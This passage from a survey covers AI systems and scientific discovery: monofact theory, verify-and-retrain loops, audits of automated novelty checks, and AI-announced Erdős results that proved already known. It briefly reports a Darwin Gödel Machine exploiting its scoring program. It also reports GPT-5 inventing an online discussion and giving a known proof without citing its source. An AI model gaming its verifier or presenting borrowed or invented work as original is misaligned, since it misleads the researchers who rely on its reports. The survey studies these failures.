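Uzunoglu and colleagues then derived a ceiling and a floor for the expected share of a model's output that consists of discoveries. Apart from small terms that depend on the size of the sample and the rarity of truths, these are

ceiling = β × (μ + miscalibration)

floor = α × (1 − ρ) × (μ − miscalibration)

where ρ is the share of the model's unseen output that falls outside the frontier. In words, the ceiling is the share of output that could be unseen, multiplied by the best odds on the frontier. The floor is the share that must be unseen, reduced by what falls outside the frontier and multiplied by the worst odds. Both results also require that the model's probabilities keep frontier statements apart from statements it has already seen.

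With μ at 30%, miscalibration at 5%, α at 20%, β at 50% and ρ at 40%, the ceiling is 0.5 × 0.35 = 17.5% and the floor is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 3%. Raising μ raises both. Monofacts are therefore a sign of future errors, as Kalai and Vempala found, but also a sign that more truths remain in the source. If all the unseen output falls outside the frontier, ρ is 1 and the floor drops to zero.

A "discovery" here is any truth that the source could have supplied but the training data lacked. It is new to the model but may have been on record for years.

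### Experiments with new materials and edited DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the prediction on two openly available models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In the materials test, a model had to give the exact formula of a crystal from a list of chemical elements, some target properties, and the crystal's geometry with the atoms' identities removed. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in a copy from September 2025.

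In the genetics test, a model received a stretch of DNA 200 letters long and had to find the single edit that would change the DNA's activity in three types of human cell by specified amounts. The data came out in October 2024, after the cutoff dates of both models' original training data. But the test examples were a random sample from the same dataset as the training examples, so the test did not separate them by date.

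The researchers built training sets of equal size with monofact rates from 0% to 100%. In the materials test, they counted a combination of elements as a monofact if it appeared only once. In the genetics test, they counted a sequence as one if it shared no more than 150 letters with any other. They first trained the models to give answers directly, then trained them on further examples with reasoning written by Claude Opus 5.

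Discovery rose with the monofact rate in both fields, for both models, after both stages of training, and with either one attempt or sixteen. These are the results for gpt-oss-20b on materials, as the percentage of test problems that it solved at least once in sixteen attempts:

| What the model received | No monofacts | Half monofacts | All monofacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
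| Everything except the crystal's geometry | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

The geometry helped the model at every monofact rate, but monofacts improved its results by about as much without the geometry. That improvement was moderate, since the model solved more than a fifth of the problems with no monofacts. In the theory, a monofact is a single statement, while in the experiment it is a whole combination of elements, so even a training set with a monofact rate of zero can consist of formulas that each appear once.

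Discovery increased with the monofact rate even when the number of different combinations stayed the same, so variety can't explain the whole effect. A set with more monofacts usually covers more combinations of elements, so the researchers drew 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations each time. At a monofact rate of zero, every combination appeared twice. At 40%, the highest rate they tested, 4,000 combinations appeared once and the other 1,000 appeared six times each.

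Repeated training removed the effect. When gpt-oss-20b trained on the second-stage data three or five times instead of once, its miscalibration increased with the monofact rate, and discovery stayed roughly flat. This is consistent with the floor, which falls as miscalibration grows. Letting the model reason at greater length raised its scores but did not change the trend.

The benefit mostly stayed within a field. Models trained only on the DNA task did much worse on materials, and the number of monofacts in their DNA data made no difference. When the researchers mixed DNA examples into the materials training, a higher monofact rate in the DNA data generally helped a little, but not consistently. Training on monofacts therefore does not seem to produce a general skill of discovery.

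When the test materials came from the same 2024 copy of the database as the training data, errors and discoveries both rose with the monofact rate. On the later materials, about 98% to 99% of the output was unseen at every monofact rate, so the unseen share could increase almost no further. There, a higher monofact rate led to more discoveries and fewer errors. The ratio of discoveries to errors can therefore improve, at least when the test materials differ from the training data.

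The scoring accepted only the recorded answer. A different formula might meet the same requirements, and a different edit might have the same effect on the cells, so the test may have counted some real discoveries as errors. But the task was narrower than finding a material from scratch, because the model already had the elements. It solved 13.9% of the problems in sixteen attempts from a list of elements alone. All the answers were also already in a database by the time of the test.

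### Can a detector learn to pick out the errors?

Only someone with the answer key can tell which of a model's sixteen attempts is right. A program that could sort true guesses from false ones would remove the need for a key. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a program typically can't learn to do this from true statements alone. If it also gets false statements labelled as false, it can in principle learn to do so whenever the possible "languages" (sets of true statements) can be listed, even if the list is infinite.

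This result resembles the limits that Fang and colleagues proved for novelty detection. It implies that a detector might separate new truths from new errors without checking them, but only if someone has already checked other statements and labelled the false ones. The proof doesn't give the number of labels needed or cover labels that are sometimes wrong.

The models' internal signals can't replace these labels. The signals that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma help show whether a model can recall a fact about a named person or thing, but a model can't recall whether an unproved conjecture is true.

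### Generating, checking, storing and retraining

Other systems check their output and learn from whatever passes. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, give a mathematical model of this process, which repeats four steps:

1. Generate a batch of candidates.
2. Check each one with a verifier.
3. Store those that the verifier accepts.
4. Retrain the generator on the store.

FunSearch worked in a similar way, except that it showed its best programs to the language model instead of retraining it.

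If there are finitely many truths to find, the process is certain to find them all eventually under four conditions. It must never lose a truth it has stored. Every undiscovered truth must keep a large enough chance of appearing. The verifier must accept each truth with at least some fixed probability, and it must never accept a falsehood. The verifier can sometimes reject a truth because this only delays the discovery, whereas accepting a falsehood adds an error to the store.

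Retraining can violate the second condition through *lock-in*. Each round makes the stored results more likely and everything else less likely. Suppose each batch has 100 candidates, and an undiscovered theorem starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per candidate. If that probability stayed the same, the theorem would be certain to appear eventually. If it halves every round, the expected number of appearances over all future rounds is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2, and the chance that the theorem never appears is about 82%. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, reinforcement learning narrowed the range of problems that models could solve, which may be a mild form of the same effect.

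The remedy is to pull the generator back in every round towards a fixed source, such as the original model. Avestimehr and colleagues call this *anchoring*. Write Q(x) for the generator's present probability of producing x, B(x) for its probability under the fixed source, and s(x) for a score that is 1 if x is in the store and 0 otherwise. The new probability of x is proportional to

[Q(x) × B(x)^λ × e^(η s(x))]^(1/(1+λ))

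where η sets the strength of the reward for stored results and λ the strength of the anchor. If the generator starts out identical to the fixed source, the probability of x never falls below B(x) × e^(−η/λ). With η = 1 and λ = 0.5, it never falls below about a seventh of its original value. The theorem in the example then has at least a 1.3% chance of appearing in every round, so it is certain to appear in the end.

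Anchoring can't introduce anything that the fixed source would never produce. But a language model gives almost any string of words some probability, so the practical question is whether a truth is likely enough to appear before the money for generating text runs out.

### The rising cost of each discovery

Even an anchored system slows down, because it keeps generating truths it has already found. If the j-th most likely truth has probability proportional to 1/j^α, with α above 1, the work needed to find D different truths grows in proportion to D^α. (This α is unrelated to the odds on the frontier.) If α is 1.5, ten times as many discoveries take about 32 times as much work, and if α is 2, they take 100 times as much. Avestimehr and colleagues suggest 1.2 for research mathematics, which would mean about 16 times as much work, but they present the figure as an illustration, not a measurement.

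The law probably exaggerates the slowdown in fields where one discovery makes many others easier. One such discovery is entanglement by path identity, the concept that Krenn and colleagues drew from one surprising design. In the model, a stored result can make related truths more likely, but the anchor limits both increases and decreases in their likelihood. Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that treating discoveries as separate items leaves out changes in concepts.

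### When errors accumulate faster than discoveries

A verifier that wrongly accepts a small fraction of falsehoods may be good enough at first and then become inadequate as new truths grow rarer. Let U be the share of output that is false and M the share that consists of truths not yet in the store. If the verifier accepts a fraction δ of the falsehoods and a fraction r of the new truths, then

new errors stored / new truths stored ≈ (δ × U)/(r × M)

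provided that the same new truth seldom appears twice in one batch. (Here δ is an error rate, not the probability in Kalai and Vempala's formula.) Suppose half of all output is false, the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of it, and it accepts every new truth. Errors then enter the store at a rate of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5% of output. They outnumber discoveries as soon as new truths fall below 0.5% of output. The table gives the expected results per 100,000 candidates:

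| New truths as a share of output | New truths stored | Errors stored | Share of these additions that are wrong | False acceptance rate needed to keep that share at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 500 | 9% | 1.1% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0.11% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 500 | 91% | 0.011% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row. The share of errors among the additions rises only because the system has already found the easier truths. To keep errors at 10% of the additions, the verifier's false acceptance rate has to fall in proportion to the supply of new truths.

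Retraining makes accumulated errors worse, because the system rewards a stored falsehood just as it rewards a stored truth and so generates it more often. Anchoring limits this increase but doesn't remove the falsehood from the store.

The system can't tell new truths from new errors by counting how many different results it produces. A Good–Turing estimate based on one batch estimates the chance that the next candidate will be absent from that batch. If every candidate in the batch is different, the estimate is 100%, even if all of them are wrong.

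The calculation assumes that the verifier judges each candidate independently. Real verifiers may have blind spots, and a system that trains on what its verifier accepts could learn to exploit them, as one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine exploited its scoring program. Then δ would rise during the search, and errors would take over sooner than in the table.

### What a reliable verifier changes

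The exchange rate applies to guesses before anyone has checked them. Checking multiplies the odds by r/δ:

truths accepted / errors accepted = γ/(1 − γ) × r/δ

If each guess has a 20% chance of being true, 100 guesses contain on average 20 truths and 80 errors. A verifier that accepts every truth and 1% of errors would pass 20 truths and 0.8 errors, which raises the ratio from one truth for every four errors to 25 truths for every error. But if only one guess in a million is true, the same verifier passes about 10,000 errors for each truth. A more ambitious search, in which fewer guesses are true, therefore needs a more reliable verifier.

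A proof checker comes close to δ = 0 for proofs written in a formal language. Wrong guesses then waste computing time but don't enter the store, so a model can guess wildly as long as it occasionally succeeds. New materials are harder to check, because both simulations and laboratory tests can pass a bad candidate or reject a good one. Some scientific hypotheses would take years or new instruments to test, so a system working alone could store almost none of them.

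Avestimehr and colleagues think that people can help most where automatic checking is weak or the search has stalled. In their model, the gains from different kinds of help multiply together. For example, discoveries increase fourfold (2 × 1.6 × 1.25) if an expert's guidance doubles the share of new truths in the output, expert review raises the share of those truths that get accepted from 50% to 80%, and the expert's own ideas add a quarter to the total. This assumes that the expert's ideas do not duplicate the system's. Guidance can also direct the search to places that the generator would almost never reach.

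In NOVA, a truth counts as new if it is missing from the system's own store, so even a perfect verifier does not show that the truth is new to the record.

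## How well do automated checks judge whether a research idea is new?

Many systems that generate research ideas use an automated *novelty check*, which searches the literature for similar work and classifies each idea as new or not new. The result matters because a system usually discards the ideas that fail and uses its computing budget on the ones that pass.

### Search, compare, decide

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI released in 2024, checks novelty in a typical way. A language model turns the idea into a search query and sends it to Semantic Scholar, an online index of research papers. The model reads the titles and abstracts of up to ten results, then either gives a verdict or searches again, up to ten times. Chain-of-Ideas, another research system, makes at most three searches. If its language model finds a paper nearly identical to the idea, the system drops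 the idea and generates another. Some systems never reject an idea outright and only use a model to rate its originality or pick the most novel of several ideas.

All these searches can miss a paper that describes the same idea in different words. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection*, gave an example in which a reworded idea looked less similar to the original, by an ordinary measure of text similarity, than quite different ideas did. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, therefore built a check that searches more widely and then narrows the results:

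1. Search by keywords, by likely titles and by passages that resemble the idea.
2. Convert the idea and each paper into an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and keep the closest papers.
3. Have a language model rank those papers by how well they match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application.
4. Have a language model compare the idea with the top papers and give a verdict, guided by examples that experts have labelled.

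An idea passes if it differs from each of those papers in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation, or if it combines or applies them in a new way. This standard is generous because an old method tested in a new way would pass.

### Known ideas that passed as new

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the AI Scientist on reducing the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Its novelty check labelled all ten ideas it generated as new, along with two that the researchers supplied. Several were well known, including micro-batching, an established way of feeding training data to a model in small portions. One of the supplied ideas, "e-fold cross-validation", already appeared under that name in papers listed on Semantic Scholar, so differences in wording can't explain every miss. The test was small, with one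 dataset and an older model, GPT-4o, and the check had rejected a few ideas in earlier trials.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had people look for the papers that automated checks miss. Thirteen specialists in language processing examined 50 AI-written documents: 36 new proposals, four that Chenglei Si and colleagues had published as examples from their own idea generator, and ten papers by the AI Scientist. The specialists were told to presume plagiarism and search for the source. They scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (a one-to-one copy of an existing method), and Gupta and Pruthi asked the suspected sources' authors to confirm every score of 4 or 5. Counting only confirmed scores, 24% of the documents were plagiarised, or 36% with the cases in which the authors could not be reached.

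One of the four published examples proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". It matched an existing method step by step, but renamed that method's weighted adjacency matrix. Si and colleagues' experts, who rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones, had not noticed the match, probably because nobody had asked them to look for a source. Gupta and Pruthi's specialists did look for sources, which may have biased them toward finding copying. In four cases, the source's authors lowered the specialist's score by two points or more. Their study included no human-written proposals, so it doesn't show whether people borrow less.

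A controlled test showed which step fails most often. GPT-4o rewrote 480 published papers as disguised proposals, and two language models tried to detect the copying:

| What the model received | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models recognised most copies when given the source, so the main difficulty was finding it. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, detected none of the 36 copies it was given. But every proposal in this test was a copy, so a check that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

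### Rejecting copies without rejecting new ideas

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, measured both kinds of error in an audit. They built four sets of proposals, 1,060 in all:

- 400 disguised versions of published papers, which a check should reject;
- 400 ideas that researchers later partly realised, which it should pass;
- 160 proposals based on conference submissions in which a reviewer had disputed the novelty of one contribution;
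- 100 hybrids, each a later-realised idea with one published contribution added.

The disguises came from 100 ICML 2026 conference papers that first appeared online after March 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote four for each paper, and 380 remained after Liu and colleagues dropped five papers for lack of related work. The easiest disguises only changed "we did" to "we propose", while the hardest started from a different theoretical problem and left out all names and exact figures. The same model did the judging in nearly all the checks. Its training data ended in January, so it should not have known the papers. Each check judged every disguise twice against a pool of up to 20 related papers. It should reject the proposal when the pool included the original paper and accept it when the pool did not.

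For the later-realised ideas, Sonnet generated 3,000 proposals from 30 recent papers. Claude Opus 4.6 then compared each proposal's contributions with earlier papers and with papers published after March 2026. A proposal qualified if the later papers had established at least one of its contributions and the earlier ones had established none. These are the results for the two main sets:

| Check | Copies caught, of 380 | Rejected when the original was absent, of 380 | Later-realised ideas rejected |
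|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| Chain-of-Ideas | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw (compares wording only) | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov (the audit's own check) | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Suppose a system generates 1,000 ideas and 240 of them copy existing work, matching the 24% that Gupta and Pruthi confirmed. At these rates, the check by Si and colleagues would remove all 240 copies but also about 730 of the 760 new ideas. ScholarEval would keep all 1,000 ideas. Chain-of-Ideas would remove about 232 copies and about 29 new ideas.

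ScholarEval's zeros result partly from the audit's design. ScholarEval scores ideas without accepting or rejecting them, so Liu and colleagues had to choose a cut-off. With the best possible cut-off, it would have caught 359 copies and rejected 29.5% of the ideas that were later realised.

In the audit, both checks rejected far too many ideas, which looks like the reverse of the earlier results. Gupta and Pruthi found that the check by Si and colleagues removed only about 1% of proposals, and the AI Scientist's check passed all twelve ideas in the test by Beel and colleagues. In those earlier tests the checks had to search the whole literature, whereas in the audit they were given pools already full of closely related papers, and a newer model made the comparison. The effects of these two changes were not measured separately, but a check's error rates in one setting are evidently a poor guide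 to those in another.

### One proposal, claim by claim

Even very original papers build on known parts, so ClaimNov examines a proposal's claims separately. One of the hardest disguises concealed a paper about reinforcement learning. The paper's method keeps training stable by limiting how much the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities varies. ClaimNov processed the disguise in these steps:

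1. A small language model extracted the proposal's claims and labelled each as a problem, method, result or resource (such as a dataset).
2. For each claim, the program found the closest claims of the same kind in the pool.
3. The small model rated how fully each of those covered the proposal's claim, from 1 to 5. A rating of L counts as coverage of (L − 1)/4, so a 4 counts as 0.75.
4. The program averaged the coverage, giving each match half the weight of the one before, and subtracted the average from 1 to get the claim's novelty.
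5. A stronger model read the claims, their matches and the abstracts, and gave the verdict.

| Claim | Kind and weight | Best match | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training is more stable if the method controls the distribution of actions | Method, 0.2 | The original paper, rated 4 | 0.39 |
| A soft limit on the probability ratio achieves this | Method, 0.2 | The original paper, rated 4 | 0.39 |
| The method clearly outperforms a standard one | Result, 0.3 | The original paper, rated 4 | 0.38 |
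| The tests cover language-model reasoning and robot control | Problem, 0.4 | Another paper, rated 2 | 0.75 |

The proposal's overall score is the weighted average:

(0.2 × 0.39 + 0.2 × 0.39 + 0.3 × 0.38 + 0.4 × 0.75) / (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) ≈ 0.52

We can't judge the case by that number. The stronger model rejected the proposal because one paper already covered its first three claims, and the model named the right paper. When Liu and colleagues removed that paper from the pool, the model accepted the same proposal.

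Listing the claims mainly reduces false alarms. When the stronger model read the eight closest abstracts instead of the list, it caught slightly more copies (373) but rejected 11.8% of the later-realised ideas. A stricter rule, which rejected a proposal if any paper established its central claim, caught all 380 copies but rejected 56.8% of the later-realised ideas.

ClaimNov's lead over Chain-of-Ideas on these two sets is not statistically significant. ClaimNov also cost more in a trial with pools of about 180 papers, at 8.7 cents per idea compared with 4.7 for Chain-of-Ideas. It did better on the 100 hybrids, where the right response is to pass the proposal and point out the borrowed part. ClaimNov passed 91 of them, and Chain-of-Ideas passed 76. But ClaimNov named the source of the borrowed part as the closest match in only 25 cases, while a simple search for matching words ranked it first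 in 74.

### Ideas that repeat earlier work by accident

A disguised paper is an artificial kind of repetition, because the whole proposal comes from one source. A system that generates ideas may also repeat earlier work unintentionally, and ClaimNov was much worse at catching that. Liu and colleagues tested it on 407 of the generated ideas, each of which Opus had matched to an earlier paper that did the same thing. ClaimNov rejected 18% of them, while the version that read abstracts rejected 55%.

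Opus was often wrong, so people checked 15 of these ideas and judged that nine had already been done. ClaimNov, in a slightly simplified form, rejected one of the nine. The version that read abstracts rejected seven of the nine, but it also rejected three of the six new ideas.

People also compared 45 of the later-realised ideas with 20 earlier papers each and judged only 28 to be new. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, Liu and colleagues estimated that about 60% of the whole set was new. ClaimNov rejected two of the 28 new ideas and none of the 17 old ones. Chain-of-Ideas rejected none of the 28 and two of the 17. The sample is small, but these results suggest that both checks raise few false alarms partly because they accept almost anything that isn't a close copy.

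The pools of papers were also much smaller than the real literature. When Liu and colleagues enlarged them from 20 papers to about 200, ClaimNov caught 28 of the 40 hardest disguises, down from 35. A pass means only that the check did not detect the idea in the papers it was given. All the proposals concern AI research in English, and Sonnet wrote the proposals it later judged, which could bias the results.

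### Measuring how crowded the surrounding literature is

A program can count how many papers lie near the idea instead of looking for one that matches it. This works like the distance scores for unfamiliar photographs, but with embeddings of abstracts in place of image features. However, the same distance indicates different degrees of novelty in different fields, because papers lie closer together in some fields than in others.

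Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, correct for this with a score called *Relative Neighbor Density*. Write D(x) for the average distance from an idea or paper x to its 50 nearest papers. The program finds the 100 papers nearest to the idea and calculates

score = the percentage of those papers whose D is no larger than the idea's D

If the idea's D is 0.30, and 90 of the 100 papers have a D of 0.30 or less, the score is 90. The idea then lies in a sparser place than most of the papers around it. Wang and colleagues compared this score with two alternatives, using AUROC:

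| Method | Computer science | Medicine | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Neighbor Density | 0.820 | 0.765 | 0.795 |
| Average distance to the five closest papers | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.362 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a literature search | 0.813 | 0.616 | 0.597 |

In the mixed test, the papers labelled new came from medicine and the others from computer science. Plain distance did worse than guessing on this test, a problem the relative score was meant to solve.

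The labels are the weak part of this evidence. Wang and colleagues labelled papers from leading venues in 2024 and 2025 as new, and older, highly cited papers as not new, so a program that read only the dates would score a perfect 1.0. Highly cited papers also attract follow-up work on similar ideas, so the test may measure how much people have since written on a subject rather than whether the idea was new when it appeared.

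### Predicting what experts think

Shibayama, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain more broadly in *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators* that researchers keep publishing new measures of novelty while testing them against weak proxies. Expert opinion is an obvious alternative, and peer review supplies a lot of it.

In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) used a language model to summarise 1,381 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2022 and 2023 as short research ideas. They converted the reviewers' ratings into a novelty score for each idea, from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative). Each tested model receives the idea with about 25 related papers, so it doesn't have to search for them. GPT-5 did best of seven models, with an F1 score of 17.2 out of 100. F1 penalises both missed and mistaken answers, and here it weights all five novelty scores equally.

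No model correctly gave any idea a 1, and most of the models' scores were 3 or 4. Across the 277 test ideas, GPT-5 was off by 0.93 points on average, while a program that always answered 3 would be off by only 0.86.

The models' explanations matched the reviewers' much better than their scores did. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. The models seem to have noticed the right similarities and differences but weighed them differently from the reviewers. The ICLR forms asked reviewers to rate novelty and significance together, which may account for some of the gap. *Can AI Really Understand Scientific Novelty?*, by Wu, Zhao and colleagues, describes a similar pattern in a test built from 1,684 paper-review pairs. The models wrote fluently about novelty but missed fine distinctions, and general-purpose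 models were too positive.

The largest collection of expert judgements comes from a contest that the University of Sussex, RAND Europe and several partners launched in 2025. More than 41,000 experts rated the novelty of 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines (Anajama, 2026, *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project explores how AI can spot novel scientific research*). The organisers did not define novelty in advance, so a new theory, method, dataset or combination of ideas could count. Thirty teams tried to predict the ratings without seeing them, according to the news report *AI identifies scientific novelty*. A team from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany came closest, with a system that uses a language model to assess each paper's full text and references.

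Funders could use such predictions to identify promising work years before it accumulates citations. RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* plans to examine risks including perverse incentives and unfairness, and whether the tools work equally well in every discipline.

### How far experts agree

If experts disagree about which ideas are new, no check can match all of them. Two of the authors in the study by Shahid and colleagues judged 51 ideas as novel, moderately novel or not novel. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They then removed the middle category, fixed a definition of novelty and judged 51 ideas using only the papers supplied. This time they agreed on 43 of the 51, or 84.3%. Chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement, so

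kappa = (0.843 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.68

Even with the narrower question, they disagreed about nearly one idea in six. In half of those cases, one of them had overlooked a detail in a paper.

Conference reviewers disagree more. Schopf and Färber kept only the submissions whose novelty ratings all lay within one point of each other, which removed 45% of the original 6,410. Some of that spread arose because each reviewer rated technical and empirical novelty separately. The filter makes the remaining scores more trustworthy, but it also removes the most disputed cases from the benchmark.

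People can disagree about whether a reviewer is disputing a paper's novelty. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, two annotators read 100 reviews that a language model had selected as disputes. They agreed in 81 cases on whether the dispute was genuine, and in 73 on whether the model had identified the earlier paper the reviewer meant. After a third annotator settled the differences, only 40 of the 100 had both a genuine dispute and the right paper. ClaimNov ranked the earlier paper first for 21% of the 160 disputed proposals, and mistakes in the labels probably explain part of that low figure.

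Combining many opinions can cancel out individual errors, just as a vote among weak chess players removes some of their blunders. Ben Steyn of the UK Metascience Unit, who helped organise the contest, concluded that a program can detect the experts' consensus more reliably than an individual expert can. That is plausible, but Anajama gives no figure for how often the experts agreed. There were also only slightly more experts than papers, so most papers received a single opinion unless many experts rated several papers.

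A program trained to predict expert opinion will also learn the mistakes that experts share. If experts all overlook the same earlier paper, as can happen with a forgotten proof in mathematics, the program that best predicts their opinion will rate a rediscovery as new.

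## How many of AI's announced mathematical results were already known?

Mathematics gives the clearest record of what AI systems have found, because people can check with near certainty whether a result is correct. But a proof checker such as Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem is new. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which a team of Claude agents spent eleven days writing a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof would have passed the same checks if mathematicians had not already proved the theorem in the 1990s.

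Newness is also easier to investigate in mathematics than in most subjects. A correct proof never goes out of date, so a forgotten paper from 1961 still counts as a solution, and mathematicians keep public lists of unsolved problems. The most relevant list here contains the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who scattered thousands of questions through papers and letters before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, began collecting them on a website in 2023. By the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 of them "open", although that label was less informative than it looked.

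### Ten solutions that were already in print

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced on social media that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". In *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, Nusca (2025) describes what followed. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and "open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. The post disappeared, and OpenAI employees who had spread the claim apologised.

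The work behind the post was still useful. It began when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of problem 339, and the model found a published solution on the first try. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who works at OpenAI, then had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem marked open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), which Weil coauthored, described the results a month after the post. Its chapter on literature search presents the ten solutions as published work that GPT-5 had located. The chapter also lists partial progress that GPT-5 found in print for ten other problems, a corrected misprint, and one new idea, which helped people settle problem 848.

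GPT-5 was prompted to search the internet for existing solutions, and it returned references to other people's proofs. A person, not GPT-5, announced those proofs as new.

Some of the references were hard to find. Problem 515 follows from a more general result in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the question. The solution to problem 1043 is a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and it relies on earlier work in German. Even the published review of the 1961 paper omits the solution. Bubeck and colleagues conclude that "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution without finding one.

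Their paper also describes a case in which the model presented a known proof as if it were new. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory that can be restated as a puzzle. Given n points, a "test" is a set of lines joining pairs of points, and it catches a group of two or more points if an odd number of its lines lie within the group. The puzzle is to find the smallest number of tests that together catch every such group. For three points, one test made up of all three lines is enough, because each pair of points contains one line and the trio contains three.

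GPT-5 first offered several faulty arguments and invented an online discussion of the question. It then gave a correct and elegant proof that at least n/2 tests (rounded down) are necessary, and the two researchers found a method that needs exactly that many. They were excited to have settled a question they had wondered about for years, but then learned that Noga Alon had posted the same answer nearly three years earlier. His proof of the lower bound was exactly the one GPT-5 had given. When GPT-5 Pro was later asked in a fresh query whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper and the theorem number.

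The system therefore had access to the source, either from its training or online, but did not mention it when asked for a proof. An identical proof is strong but not conclusive evidence of recall, because two people could independently find the same short argument from a standard theorem.

### What 700 open problems yielded

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful accounting so far. The team, led by Google DeepMind, ran an AI agent, Aletheia, on 700 problems listed as open on Bloom's site. An automated check removed the least promising answers, and human experts judged most of the rest for correctness and novelty.

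| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 |
| Candidate solutions that remained after the automated check | 212 |
| Candidates that experts graded | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the intended problem | 13 |
| Of those, already solved by someone else | 9 |
| Of those, apparently new | 4 |

Of the graded candidates, 137 were flawed and 50 were correct but did not answer the question Erdős meant to ask. Of the 13 that answered the intended question, more than two-thirds repeated earlier work.

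The abstract instead gives five new solutions and eight old ones, and Jiang and colleagues repeat those figures. The difference comes from problem 935. Days after the study appeared, Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that the question Aletheia had answered was almost identical to one in problem 367. He had posted the same construction in a comment on that problem's page on 20 November 2025. Feng and colleagues moved the solution to the list of rediscoveries, which left four new results, but the abstract still has the old figures. Later accounts, including Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), use the corrected count.

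Problem 397 shows how little a correct proof reveals about newness. Write C(n) for the number of ways to choose n things from 2n, so that C(2) = 6, C(3) = 20, C(4) = 70 and C(6) = 924. The problem asks whether products of different numbers of this kind can be equal in only finitely many ways. Aletheia found a formula that gives infinitely many matches, of which the smallest is

C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49)

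Anyone can check this, since C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), and 20 × 70 × 3.96 = 5,544 = 6 × 924. But no one could learn from a calculation that essentially the same question had appeared in a 2012 test to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, or that someone on an internet forum had called it too easy.

The four apparently new results were mostly modest. Two settle only one part of a multi-part problem. One of those is a counterexample to a conjecture that Erdős had called perhaps too optimistic, and all its points lie on two perpendicular lines. The solution to problem 652 is a short deduction from a theorem published in 1998, which Aletheia cited with the wrong exponents. The solution to problem 1051 went further and led to a follow-up paper with a much more general theorem. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure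 rather than difficult. They also found it harder to find earlier solutions than to check whether the new ones were correct.

### Subconscious plagiarism

Feng and colleagues' checks could not rule out what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument it absorbed in training without citing the source or showing any sign in its written reasoning that one exists. "Subconscious" is a metaphor, but the model is in the same position as the pupil who had forgotten reading Varignon's theorem in a book.

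The most likely case in the study is problem 1089, about how many points can be placed in a high-dimensional space before the distances between them must take a given number of different values. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had solved it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked. According to its log, Aletheia never opened that paper. But the sequel, which has nearly the same title and authors, appears repeatedly in the log, and Aletheia's solution cites a theorem from it. Feng and colleagues think it very likely that the model had learned the argument in training.

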